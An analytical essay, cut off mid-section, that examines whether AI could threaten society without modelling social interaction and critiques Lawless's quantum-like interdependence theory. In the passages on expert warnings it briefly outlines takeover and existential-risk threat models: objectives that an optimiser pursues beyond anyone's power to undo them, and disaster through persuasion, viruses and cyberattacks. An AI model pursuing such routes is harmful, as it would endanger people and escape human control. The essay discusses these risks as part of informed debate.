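# Can AI threaten human society if it cannot model social interaction?

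## The question, the claims it answers, and the argument in steps

Scientists and entrepreneurs have warned for more than a decade that artificial intelligence (AI) could one day endanger human society, or even end the human species. One sceptical reply is that a machine could do neither without a working grasp of how people deal with one another, which no machine has. William Lawless and Donald Sofge gave a version of this reply in 2017, when they asked how AI can threaten human society if nobody, in AI or in economics, has satisfactorily modelled interdependence, which they call "the key characteristic of social interaction". Interdependence is a relation in which what each party gets or does depends on what the others do, so nobody can describe the group by adding up descriptions of its members. Their examples include a baseball team and a divorcing couple.

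Lawless worked in the departments of mathematics and psychology at Paine College in Augusta, Georgia. Sofge was a computer scientist in the Distributed Autonomous Systems Group of the US Naval Research Laboratory. They put their question in the online abstract of *Evaluations*, the closing chapter of Lawless, Mittu and colleagues' *Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence: A Threat or Savior?* (2017). The book grew out of two symposia at Stanford, one in 2015 on autonomy and cyber threats and one in 2016 on using AI to reduce human error. Most of it deals with practical matters, such as how to verify an autonomous system or how one operator can supervise several drones, and only a few paragraphs discuss the danger to humanity. The question does not appear in the printed chapter, where Lawless and Sofge note that Bill Gates and others worry about superintelligent AI, and answer that AI "has not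 been able to satisfactorily model the human-human interaction". A reader has to piece the argument together from the abstract and the chapter.

### The warnings of 2014 and the quarrel over them

In December 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race", as the BBC reported in *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He argued that such an AI would redesign itself ever faster, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. The same report quoted Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot. He expected people to stay in charge of the technology for "a decently long time", but conceded that nobody could know what a machine cleverer than humans would do.

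Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had spoken some weeks earlier, on 24 October, at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In reply to a question from the audience, he said the biggest existential threat was probably AI, "if I were to guess", according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). His more widely repeated remark from the same event was that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Kedmey (2014) reported that remark and Musk's call for international regulation in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*.

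Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who led the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016 that most experts saw no such threat. His evidence was a one-question survey, which AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reproduces. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked 193 of its fellows when "we" would achieve superintelligence, and 80 answered. The question used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Nobody chose the next ten years, six chose ten to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years, and 20 chose never. Bostrom's definition lists "social skills" among the fields, so the three quarters who expected superintelligence at some date also expected machines with better social skills than any person has.

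Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in the same magazine within about six weeks with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni had not asked anyone in his survey about danger. He had treated anything more than 25 years off as beyond the foreseeable horizon and counted everyone who gave such a date as unworried, including Russell, who had chosen "more than 25 years" and was worried. Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about harm, and more than half of those who responded saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or catastrophic for humanity. Dafoe and Russell argued that the risk comes from giving objectives to an optimising process more intelligent than the people who specified them, when nobody can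 foresee the results or perhaps undo them. This risk does not require malice or consciousness. Etzioni answered on 2 November. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump, but stood by his data and left time to settle the remaining disagreement.

In the introduction to their book, Lawless and colleagues cite Etzioni as the dissenting voice. His objection was about timing and about who believes what. The closing chapter adds a different point, that machines lack a specific ability.

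Expert opinion has not settled since. In September 2026, AI Impacts published a new round of its survey of AI researchers, with answers from December 2024. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, according to the Hungarian outlet Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Only about one in ten of the invited researchers replied. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers broader questions, and Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reads the answers as showing that existential threat is not their main worry. Both findings can be right, since a researcher may give a disaster a 10% chance and still worry more about a more immediate problem. Neither finding bears directly on whether a machine can model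 social life.

### Systems, agents and robots

An AI system is software that performs tasks for which people would use judgement, such as recognising a face, forecasting a price or writing a letter. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal. It is usually a language model with software tools. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it. Autonomy is the ability to pursue a task in situations the designers did not foresee, without a person directing each step. An autonomous robot has this ability and a body with which it senses and acts in the physical world.

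Philosophers also use "autonomy" in a stronger sense, in which a system generates its own goals. Wheeler notes in *Autonomy* that unease about autonomous AI is most vivid when people picture a superintelligence with such goals. A warehouse robot that finds its own way round a fallen box is not autonomous in this sense. Lawless and Sofge use the word differently again. For them, full autonomy belongs to a whole arrangement of competing teams and neutral onlookers, and no single machine could have it.

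The difference between robots and other AI systems affects the scope of the paper's argument. The abstract describes the warnings as claims that "autonomous robots in society may 1 day threaten human existence", and it uses "AI" and "AI-robots" interchangeably. But Hawking and Musk spoke of artificial intelligence in general, as do those who warn today. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, named talking to people, designing viruses and carrying out cyberattacks as routes to disaster, International Business Times reported in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). An AI would not need a body to do any of these.

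### Three sizes of danger

The smallest danger is injury to people. One example, from the 2017 book, is a damaged drone that keeps flying under its own control. Another is a robot guide that people in a simulated emergency kept following after it had led them the wrong way.

A threat to society is a danger of lasting damage, short of extinction, to the institutions and cooperation that people rely on. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which questioned 272 experts over several rounds, gives a sense of scale. It defined "catastrophe" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The last of these comes closest to a threat to society, because a very destructive hurricane can cost $100 billion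 without doing lasting damage to a country's institutions.

An existential threat is a danger of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The AI Impacts surveys use nearly the same idea in their question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes.

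Lawless and Sofge set out to answer claims about human existence, but the question they pose is about human society. Whether a conclusion about one applies to the other depends on how the harm would occur.

### Three senses of "model"

To model something is to have a representation that predicts or reproduces it well enough for a stated purpose. The definition requires a stated purpose because a representation that serves one purpose can be useless for another. For example, a bus map helps a visitor get across town but doesn't show where the hills are.

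In the case of social interaction, "model" can mean three things:

- **Predict.** The system forecasts what people will do, for instance who will win an election or whether two firms will merge.
- **Reproduce.** The system generates behaviour with the same structure as the real thing, as when simulated pedestrians jam at a doorway or a group of robots shares out work as a human team would.
- **Act successfully upon.** The system gets the result it is after from people, as a salesman does when he closes a sale.

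In ordinary life, one of these abilities can exist without the others. An insurer can predict quite accurately how many of its customers will die next year without being able to reproduce a day in any of their lives. A novelist can write a convincing family quarrel without knowing what the family next door will do tomorrow. A baby gets fed by crying, though it has at most a simple representation of its parents. So success in acting on people is at best a sign of a model in the strict sense.

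All three senses appear in the 2017 texts. Lawless and Sofge complain in the abstract that a wrong understanding of interdependence "precludes successful social predictions". They also ask whether interdependence "can be modeled satisfactorily for robots", which concerns reproducing it. The printed chapter turns to acting well among others. It considers machines meant to join a human team in defending a computer network, or to replace a team in a warehouse, and says they "will likely disappoint" if they take on such roles without considering the interplay between those involved.

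### The argument as premises

As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. To threaten human society, AI must be able to model social interaction.
2. AI cannot model social interaction.
3. So AI cannot threaten human society.

The argument is valid if "model" means the same thing throughout, and anyone who accepts both premises then has to accept the conclusion. But suppose that threatening a society required the ability to act successfully on people, and that AI lacked the ability to predict them. Both premises would sound true, but the conclusion would not follow from them.

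Lawless and Sofge never state the premise that a threat requires a model. They only imply it by asking "how can AI threaten human society when...", which makes sense as an objection only if a threat would need the missing model. The nearest they come to a reason is the remark about machines that disappoint in teams, which concerns how useful a machine is, not how dangerous it is.

Lawless and Sofge's question can also be read more weakly, as mainly a doubt about forecasts. Just before asking it, they place the warnings about robots alongside two other confident claims. In 2003, macroeconomists claimed that their tools would prevent future financial collapses, and in 2015, social scientists claimed that people can learn to forecast political winners. Lawless and Sofge say that the financial crisis and the Brexit vote refuted these claims. In the question itself, they add that interdependence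 "invalidates" experimental social science. On this reading, nobody understands social interaction well enough to predict what AI will do to a society, so nobody is entitled to announce that it will end one. But the same ignorance would equally undermine a claim that AI is harmless, so the conclusion that AI *cannot* threaten society needs the stronger reading.

The one premise they spell out is that an AI without a satisfactory model of interdependence could not model human interaction effectively or be a "wellspring of innovation", as interdependence has been for humans. They accept that AI-robots may be able to communicate among themselves and with humans, and to beat humans at board games. The printed chapter adds poker and a medical diagnosis (of pulmonary hypertension) at which AI did better than cardiologists. They even foresee a robot assistant taking control from a pilot or driver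 when the human and robot stop working well as a team.

The question in the abstract rests on a statement about the past, that interdependence "has not been satisfactorily modeled". Two sentences later, Lawless and Sofge make a claim about the future, writing that if AI cannot model interdependence satisfactorily, "nor will AI ever be able to model human interaction effectively". The "ever" does not follow if "cannot" means only that AI is unable to do so at present. It does follow if "cannot" means that AI is unable to do so in principle, but the failures up to 2017 are not enough to establish that.

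The conclusion depends on whether AI's inability to model social interaction is a present or a permanent limit. Let M(t) mean "some AI system in year t can model social interaction", and T(t) mean "AI can threaten human society in year t". The unstated premise is that T(t) implies M(t) for every t. If the limit is present, not-M(2017), then not-T(2017) follows, which has no bearing on later years. If the limit is permanent, not-M(t) for every t, then AI can never threaten human society. Only the second conclusion contradicts Hawking, who was speaking of a "full artificial intelligence" that did not yet exist.

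The two limits also need different evidence. Tests of existing systems can establish a present limit, but they have to be repeated as the systems change. A permanent limit needs an argument from principle, for example about what any machine could learn from records of past behaviour. Dafoe and Russell gave a well-known case of mistaking a present limit for a permanent one. On 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, called the prospect of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists have, by contrast, been right for a century and a half that nobody will build a perpetual-motion machine, because they based that claim on the conservation of energy rather than on past failures to build one.

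Lawless and Sofge do not claim to have such a law. Right after the sentence containing "ever", they write that "we need to know" whether interdependence can be modelled for robots and what limits it entails, and then offer their own mathematical model.

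## What interdependence is and how it has been put into mathematics

Lawless and Sofge's model came late in a line of work that Kurt Lewin began. Lewin was a German psychologist who emigrated to the United States in 1933 and a leading founder of social psychology. In Berlin he had worked alongside the Gestalt psychologists, who held that people hear a melody as a whole rather than as separate notes, and he applied the idea to groups. For Lewin, people form a group when they depend on one another, whether or not they are alike. The left-handed people in a city don't form a group just because they share a trait. A husband, a wife and their baby are very unlike but do form one, because whatever happens to one of them changes the situation of the other two.

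Lewin's idea is usually summarized by the slogan that a whole is greater than the sum of its parts. He saw nothing mysterious in this, and compared a group to a molecule, which has properties that its atoms lack. Two of his followers, John Thibaut and Harold Kelley, put the idea into mathematics.

### Who controls what in a payoff table

Thibaut and Kelley opened *The Social Psychology of Groups* (1959) by hoping to bring some order to an "increasingly bewildering congeries of fact", a phrase Machia quotes in her introduction to a later book. They borrowed the payoff table from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In their second book, published in 1978, they split such tables into parts that show who controls which results.

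Suppose two flatmates each decide every week whether to clean the kitchen. If both clean, each gets 3 points, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one cleans, that person gets 0 and the other gets 5. These are the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by not cooperating, though both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. The mean of the four payoffs is 2.25, and each payoff can be calculated by adding three effects to this mean or subtracting them from it.

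| Own choice | Partner's choice | Payoff | Mean | Own effect | Partner's effect | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 3 | 2.25 | −0.75 | +1.75 | −0.25 |
| Clean | Leave | 0 | 2.25 | −0.75 | −1.75 | +0.25 |
| Leave | Clean | 5 | 2.25 | +0.75 | +1.75 | +0.25 |
| Leave | Leave | 1 | 2.25 | +0.75 | −1.75 | −0.25 |

A flatmate averages 3 points when he leaves the kitchen and 1.5 when he cleans it, so his own choice moves his payoff 0.75 above or below the mean of 2.25. He averages 4 points when his partner cleans and 0.5 when she doesn't, so her choice moves his payoff 1.75 above or below the mean. Kelley and Thibaut called this second effect "fate control", because nothing he does can alter it. The joint effect is what the combination of their choices adds to or subtracts from the sum of the mean and these two effects. When both clean, that sum is 3.25 but his payoff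 is 3, so the joint effect is a loss of 0.25.

Each flatmate can gain 1.5 points by leaving the kitchen, which reduces the other's score by 3.5. Kelley and Thibaut also measured how interdependent a situation is. They squared the three effects, added them up, and calculated the share of the total that does not come from a person's own choice, which here is about 85%. Nearly all of that share is the partner's effect, and the joint effect makes up less than 2% of the total.

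In other situations there is only a joint effect. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor pass each other if both keep left or both keep right, and collide otherwise. If passing scores 1 and colliding scores 0, the mean is 0.5, the two separate effects are zero and the joint effect is ±0.5. Keeping left is neither good nor bad in itself, and knowing how often each person keeps left is not enough to work out how often they will collide.

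A payoff table is not enough to predict what people will do. In *Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems* (2022), Lawless recounts that Kelley gave up trying to explain why the preferences people had before a game failed to predict their choices in it. Kelley and Thibaut proposed that people often transform the table in their heads before acting on it. A flatmate who cares about the household's total counts 6 points if both clean, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does, so cleaning is better for him whatever the other does. To predict his choice, a researcher needs to know how much he cares about his flatmate, which is not in the table.

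So a mathematics of interdependence existed long before 2017, and researchers applied it outside the laboratory. For example, Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, used it to explain conflict between units of the same organisation. Lawless and Sofge complain that nobody had modelled interdependence "satisfactorily", but whether a model is satisfactory depends on its purpose. Lawless (2020), in *Quantum-Like Interdependence Theory Advances Autonomous Human–Machine Teams (A-HMTs)*, wants a mathematics that can determine how the members of a team should fit together to work best. A payoff table cannot do that alone, because somebody has to know the payoffs before drawing it up.

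### Dependence measured in bits

Information theory, which the engineer Claude Shannon founded in 1948, needs no payoffs, only the probabilities of what people do. Its basic quantity is entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability of one possible outcome a, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none, because nobody learns anything by tossing it. The joint entropy H(A,B) measures the uncertainty about A and B taken together. Mutual information is the amount by which it falls short of the sum of the separate entropies:

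I(A,B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B)

If A and B are independent, their joint entropy is the sum of their individual entropies, and their mutual information is zero. Mutual information increases the more that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

In three hypothetical couples, the wife and the husband each go out on half of all evenings. One couple always go out together, another decide independently, and the third take turns because someone has to stay with the baby.

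| | Always together | Independently | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both out | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Only she is out | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Only he is out | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Both at home | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Entropy of her evenings | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Entropy of his evenings | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Joint entropy | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

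Counting her evenings out and his separately would give the same totals for all three couples. The couples differ in how her evenings out line up with his. Separate counts lose this information, but comparing the partners' dated diaries would reveal it within a week or two. Mutual information doesn't distinguish the couple who are never apart in the evening from the couple who never go out together, since it is 1 bit for both.

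Checking every pair can also miss interdependence. Suppose a staircase lamp has one switch at the top and another at the bottom. The lamp is on when the switches are in different positions and off when they are in the same position, and people leave each switch up or down at random. In logic, the lamp is the "exclusive-or" of the two switches. Someone who sees only the top switch still has a 50% chance of finding the lamp on, so the top switch and the lamp share 0 bits of information. The bottom switch and the lamp also share 0 bits, as do the two switches. Yet anyone who sees both switches knows whether the lamp is on. Each of the three has an entropy of 1 bit, but together they have only 2 bits.

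If one of three colleagues came to a meeting only when exactly one of the other two did, a researcher who compared them two at a time would find no connection.

### Lawless's equations

In *The Symmetry of Interdependence in Human–AI Teams* (2025), Lawless writes that Shannon's theory covers the signals people send one another but contains "little about dependency", so he turns to quantum mechanics. The complaint is odd, because mutual information, which comes from Shannon's theory, measures dependence and is zero exactly when two variables are independent. Lawless makes it because he thinks the members of a good team merge into a unit and the information about their separate contributions disappears.

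For this he relies on the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a report that the US Air Force commissioned. It states that a team's performance "is not decomposable to, or an aggregation of, individual performances". *A Quantum-like Model of Interdependence for Embodied Human–Machine Teams* (Lawless, Moskowitz and Doctor, 2023) calls this the Academy's "seminal finding". In the report, the sentence is part of a description of what teams are, for which the committee cites two earlier publications and presents no experiment of its own.

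Other committees of the same institution have reached conclusions that limit how strongly the sentence can be read. According to the National Research Council's *Teamwork Behavior* (2015), some individual attributes, when combined across a team, predict how effective the team is, such as the members' mean cognitive ability and the agreeableness of the least agreeable member. A team's performance may thus resemble the flatmates' payoffs, with one part coming from the members singly and another from their combination. Teams can also be measured as wholes. The National Academies' *Emerging Understandings of Group-Related Characteristics* describes work by the psychologist Anita Woolley, who gave 40 groups several different types of task and found that a group that did well on one was more likely to do well on another.

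Lawless goes further than the committees. He counts the degrees of freedom of a team, that is, the number of ways in which its members can vary independently. Five strangers working separately have five. As they grow into a team the number falls, and a perfect team, which acts as a unit, has one. The logarithm of 1 is 0, and Lawless takes this to mean that the entropy of the team's structure vanishes. For two interdependent teammates, A and B, he writes:

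S(ρ_AB) = 0

S is the quantum version of entropy, and ρ_AB is the density matrix of A and B, the table of numbers physicists use to describe the state of a two-part system. In words, a well-fitted pair, taken as a whole, has no uncertainty.

The second main equation concerns energy. Lawless assumes that a team has a limited amount to spend, and that whatever it spends on holding itself together is lost to its work. Structural entropy production, or SEP, is the disorder a team generates in keeping its structure going, for instance through quarrels, policing and confusion over roles. Maximum entropy production, or MEP, is his measure of what the team achieves. He borrows the picture from hurricanes, in which the tightest structure goes with the most powerful storm. The relation between the two is:

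ΔSEP · ΔMEP ≥ 1

The Δ stands for the uncertainty in a quantity, so the equation means that the product of the two uncertainties is at least 1. If one shrinks far enough, the other has to grow. Lawless places the best teams at one extreme, with ΔSEP near zero and ΔMEP very large, and a divorcing couple, who spend their energy on the conflict, at the other. The equation has changed over time. In 2023 Lawless and his co-authors described the product as approximately constant, and Lawless (2026), in *“Squeezing” Quantum-like Interdependence Outweighs AI Risks*, a review that has not been peer-reviewed, replaces the 1 with an unspecified constant C.

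This relation is modeled on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which nobody can prepare a particle with both position and momentum sharply defined. In quantum mechanics, the principle holds because the order of two operations can matter, as it does with putting on socks and shoes. Two operations A and B "commute" if AB and BA give the same result. Lawless stipulates that interdependent quantities do not commute, writes the difference AB − BA as C, and infers the uncertainty relation from it.

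Lawless concludes that a great team cannot explain why it is great and that no one can copy it. In his view, a manager can find the right members only by trying them out and seeing whether the team's entropy falls. He also argues that measuring a team, with a questionnaire for instance, interrupts the state being measured, and that language models inherit this problem from the data they learn from.

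A further equation sets a person's beliefs at right angles to their actions:

B · A = |B| |A| cos 90° = 0

B and A are lists of numbers treated as arrows, one for what people report on a questionnaire and one for what they do. The bars denote the arrows' lengths. Since the cosine of 90° is zero, the equation amounts to a claim that the two lists are uncorrelated.

### Oil firms, science teams and failed concepts

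Lawless's longest-running evidence concerns redundancy, meaning team members who aren't needed. He predicted that they would weaken a team's interdependence and therefore its performance. To test this, he compared the world's top oil firms and found that those based in democracies had significantly fewer workers than those in authoritarian countries. His standard example compares Exxon, which had about 61,000 employees, with Sinopec, which had 374,791. By his account, the two produced about the same amount of oil at the time. He reports a similar result for armed forces and has since extended the comparison to whole countries.

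The large difference in staffing does not show that the extra workers at Sinopec were redundant in Lawless's sense. A company's headcount also depends on how much work it contracts out, what it does besides producing oil, how cheap labour is and, in a state-owned firm, whether the government wants it to provide jobs. Lawless did not measure how interdependent the teams inside either company were.

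In 2020 he added a smaller test, using the five oil firms that happened to appear in a chart on the front page of the *Wall Street Journal* (Apache, Cabot, Chevron, Exxon Mobil and Occidental). He compared the fall in their share prices since the start of the year with the fall on one day of the March oil shock, adjusting for revenue per employee. The fit was almost perfect, with an R² of 0.97, and he concluded that redundancy harms performance before and during a shock. But the fall since January includes the fall on that day, so the two figures would be correlated to some extent whatever the firms' staffing. All five firms are also American, so the sample provides no evidence about authoritarian governments.

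Jonathon Cummings studied 500 science teams in the database of the US National Science Foundation. According to Lawless, the best teams were fully interdependent and the worst were interdisciplinary. This is Lawless's most relevant evidence, because it concerns how well teams do. But Cummings's research did not set out to test Lawless's equations, and in 2023 Lawless and colleagues themselves called the link between interdependence and quality an "anecdotal finding". Another study by Cummings, with Martine Haas, looked at participation, which a researcher can record person by person. The National Academies report that it found teams do better when their scientists participate in them more fully.

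The result about interdisciplinary teams is also hard to reconcile with the theory. Lawless holds that teams do best when their members have "orthogonal" roles with little overlap, like the cook, the waiter and the cashier in a small restaurant. A physicist, a biologist and a statistician overlap about as little, so the theory seems to predict that they would do well. Lawless answers that interdisciplinary teams fit together badly unless experience makes up for it. But he has no way of measuring fit before knowing how the team performed, which weakens this answer.

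He also cites research showing that about half of company mergers succeed as a sign that finding the right partner is largely random. But a 50% success rate doesn't show that success is random, because the successful mergers may have had something in common beforehand that could have been used to predict them.

As evidence of a gap between belief and behaviour, Lawless cites several well-known ideas in psychology that ran into trouble. His main example is self-esteem. People who rate their self-esteem highly also rate themselves highly in other respects, but in 2005 Roy Baumeister and colleagues found that self-esteem was not linked to actual performance at school or work. Lawless also lists ego depletion (the idea that willpower runs out with use), the measurement of implicit racism, a scale for honesty, and the "superforecasters" who expected neither Brexit nor Donald Trump's election in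 2016. He attributes all these failures to questionnaires that measured beliefs, which he considers orthogonal to behaviour.

Some of the cases do fit such a gap. In an HIV-prevention trial that Lawless often cites, women reported taking their medicine 90% of the time, while blood tests found traces of it in no more than 30% of them. But over-reporting does not imply a zero correlation, since the women who claimed to take the most pills may still have taken the most. The journal retracted the honesty study because the data were fabricated, which has nothing to do with how minds work. The correlations between self-esteem and depression, suicidal thoughts and mental health in Lawless's 2026 review came from ChatGPT, which he had asked for a typical set, so they are not evidence until someone traces them to a study.

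His own research on fighter pilots comes closer to supporting the claim. Training in the air was associated with success in air combat, but education was not. This could mean that knowledge and skill are separate, or that the pilots differed too little in education for it to make a difference. Either way, the data concern individual pilots, just as the self-esteem data concern individual students. A gap between what one person believes and does differs from dependence between two people.

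### Whether a team can have less entropy than its members

The theory's most distinctive claim is that a good team's joint entropy falls to zero. In classical information theory, a whole can never have less entropy than any of its parts. For example, a complete record of what a couple did each evening includes what the wife did, so its entropy cannot be lower than that of her record alone. If a classical team's joint entropy were zero, each member's entropy and the mutual information between members would also be zero. Two sentries who never move would have zero joint entropy, for instance, even if neither depended on the other.

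In quantum mechanics, physicists can prepare two photons in an entangled state where the pair has zero entropy but each photon alone is as unpredictable as a fair coin. Their mutual information is then 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 bits, twice what two ordinary coins could share. Erwin Schrödinger described this in 1935, writing that the best possible knowledge of a whole need not include the best possible knowledge of its parts. Lawless and his co-authors quote him often and believe that Lewin took his idea of the group from him. The dates make this unlikely, because the Gestalt psychologists were already teaching in the 1920s that wholes differ from the sum of their parts.

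Lawless uses two inequalities to distinguish the quantum view from the classical one. The classical inequality is H(A,B) ≥ H(A), H(B), which means the whole has at least as much entropy as each part. The quantum inequality is S(A,B) ≤ S(A) + S(B), which means the whole has at most as much entropy as the parts added together. But the second inequality also holds in classical theory. The couple who always go out together satisfy it, since their joint entropy is 1 bit and their individual entropies add up to 2. An entangled pair is special because it violates the first inequality, and none of the evidence on oil firms, science teams or questionnaires shows a team doing so.

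Ordinary records could not show entanglement in any team, because any data set that lists what each member did on each occasion obeys the classical rule as a matter of arithmetic. Physicists detect entanglement by preparing many identical pairs, making measurements that cannot all be made on the same pair, and checking whether the correlations are stronger than any classical account allows. Nobody has a supply of identical teams, and in Lawless's own view nobody could make one.

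A team can deliver steady results while what its members do varies, which is close to what he describes. A good restaurant serves dinner on time every evening, though nobody could predict where each waiter will be standing at seven o'clock. The couple who take turns with the baby are a simpler case. Whether a given partner is home on a given evening is as uncertain as a coin toss, but exactly one parent is always home. The number of parents at home therefore has an entropy of zero, while the full record of who was at home has 1 bit. Classical probability describes this without difficulty.

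### What the trade-off would have to mean

The uncertainty relation also has problems. Heisenberg's principle is about the spread of values, not their size. A particle with a sharply defined position has a widely spread momentum, but not necessarily a large one. Lawless, however, reads a small ΔSEP as little energy lost on structure and a large ΔMEP as high performance. Taken literally, his equation would mean that a team with a very definite structure performs unpredictably. An airline crew that follows a fixed division of labour and lands safely every time seems to be a counterexample, though nobody can be sure without knowing how to measure the two quantities.

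The algebra behind the relation is also incomplete. If SEP and MEP were ordinary numbers, their product would be the same in either order and C would be zero. For C to be nonzero, they must be operators, which can be pictured as matrices. Lawless and his co-authors name one operator for structure and another for performance, but they don't give the entries of either when they derive the relation. If C is a nonzero number, no matrices of finite size can satisfy the relation. The diagonal entries of AB and BA always have the same sum, so those of AB − BA add up to zero, but a nonzero number C corresponds to a matrix with C in every diagonal entry, and those don't add up to zero. Position and momentum avoid this problem because their matrices are infinitely large.

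The 2023 and 2025 versions also contain a smaller error. In them, both SEP and its logarithm go to zero as a team becomes a unit, but the logarithm goes to zero only if SEP approaches 1. In 2020 Lawless took the logarithm of the degrees of freedom instead, which avoids the contradiction.

The most important problem is that Lawless's evidence does not include separate measurements of SEP and MEP that could be multiplied. He uses headcounts, revenue per employee, survey scores and the outcomes of mergers, none of which is an entropy. He usually infers that a team has a good structure because it performs well, as with the Hungarian football team of the early 1950s, whose members he describes as ordinary players who became great together. If performance is the evidence for good structure, no result could disprove the claim that good structure raises performance. A limit of exactly 1 is also meaningless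 without specified units, as is a limit of C without a value for C.

Lawless and colleagues can partly defend their approach because they aim to borrow what they can from quantum mechanics for a "quantum-like" model and do not claim that teams are quantum systems. Other researchers use quantum probability in this way, for instance to describe how the order of survey questions changes the answers, which can be measured by asking the questions in both orders. Lawless and colleagues mention that their non-commuting operators could represent this effect, but then derive the uncertainty relation instead. If the quantum theory is only an analogy, though, its success in physics does not support the equations about teams. Support would have to come from successful predictions that simpler ideas don't make. Most managers would have predicted that surplus staff get in the way and that people who work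 well together achieve more.

Other researchers have encouraged the theory more than they have confirmed it. Quandt, in *Human-AI Teaming*, reviews the National Academies' report and agrees with Lawless that the report supports developing a mathematical model with a trade-off between structural fitness and performance. He calls this a first step that is still to be taken. The National Academies committee judged that no work on human–AI teaming had yet progressed to computational models or to quantifying the relative importance of a team's characteristics.

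### What holds without the quantum theory

The part of Lawless's position that holds up is the claim he shares with Lewin, that separate records of individuals do not determine what they do jointly. The example of the three couples proves this using only percentages, and the staircase lamp example extends it to records of pairs. This limits what anyone, human or machine, can work out from separate records, but it doesn't prevent a machine from learning about joint behaviour from records of what people do together.

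Interdependence is hard to learn from observation because a full description of it takes so many numbers. If each person in a group either does something or doesn't, describing them separately takes one probability per person. Describing their joint behaviour takes one for every possible combination except one, which makes 3 for a couple, 1,023 for ten people and more than a billion for thirty. Nobody could observe a group of thirty often enough to estimate a billion probabilities, so anyone who wants a usable model has to assume that most of the possible dependences are absent, for example that people influence one another only in pairs. That assumption would be wrong for three people who behave like the lamp and its switches.

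## Two arguments that machines cannot learn to model social life

A machine that learns about groups from records has to guess which dependences it can ignore, and it may guess badly. Lawless has since argued that better guesses would not help, because the records do not contain the interdependence. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, reach a similar conclusion from the mathematics of complex systems. Either argument, if sound, would give a reason, which the 2017 question lacked, why AI's failure to model social interaction is more than a limitation of the software at the time.

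### Whether observing people destroys the evidence

Generative AI is AI that produces text, images or other material, and language models are the best-known kind. In a conference abstract, Lawless (2025), in *The Advantages of Interdependence Outweigh AI Risks*, argued in three steps that it cannot replicate what interdependent people do:

1. Its data usually come from the products of interactions, and such data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.).
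2. By definition, i.i.d. data cannot replicate what interdependent people generate.
3. The algorithms that model the data have separable elements, such as tensors, which do not apply to an interaction that nobody can disentangle.

Data are i.i.d. if every sample comes from the same distribution and no sample depends on another, as with repeated rolls of one die. Lawless thinks that measuring an interaction interrupts it and so yields only i.i.d. data. In *The Symmetry of Interdependence in Human–AI Teams*, he compares the result to a single frame of a film.

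The comparison undermines his argument. One frame doesn't show motion, but anyone who watches the frames in order can see two people dancing. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so they are far from independent. Shuffling the frames would destroy the record of the dance, but the camera records them in order. Even a single frame shows where both dancers were at the same moment.

Lawless cites *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) for the term i.i.d. The paper uses the term for independence *between* data points, which still allows the parts of a single data point to depend on one another. If each data point is a pair, X and Y, then under suitable assumptions enough i.i.d. pairs reveal how Y depends on X. Suppose a researcher picks a thousand couples at random and notes what both partners did last night. Each couple is independent of the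 others, but the notes still show how one partner's evening relates to the other's. The second step of Lawless's argument is therefore false by definition. It would hold only if the researcher recorded the partners separately and kept no record of who was whose partner.

If observation destroyed the evidence of interdependence, people could not learn about it by observation either, yet children learn a good deal about marriage by watching their parents. Lawless could answer that humans have a second, embodied system of cognition that works through interdependence, as he claims in his 2026 review. But then the machine's handicap would be that it has no body and takes no part in social life. That is a different argument, and anyone making it would have to account for machines that talk to people all day.

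### What a language model learns from a conversation

Developers do treat documents roughly as independent samples. They feed them to a language model in random order and average its errors over them. But each document is a sequence, and the model learns how its parts depend on one another. The parts are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a text of n tokens, the model estimates the probability of the whole as a product:

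p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

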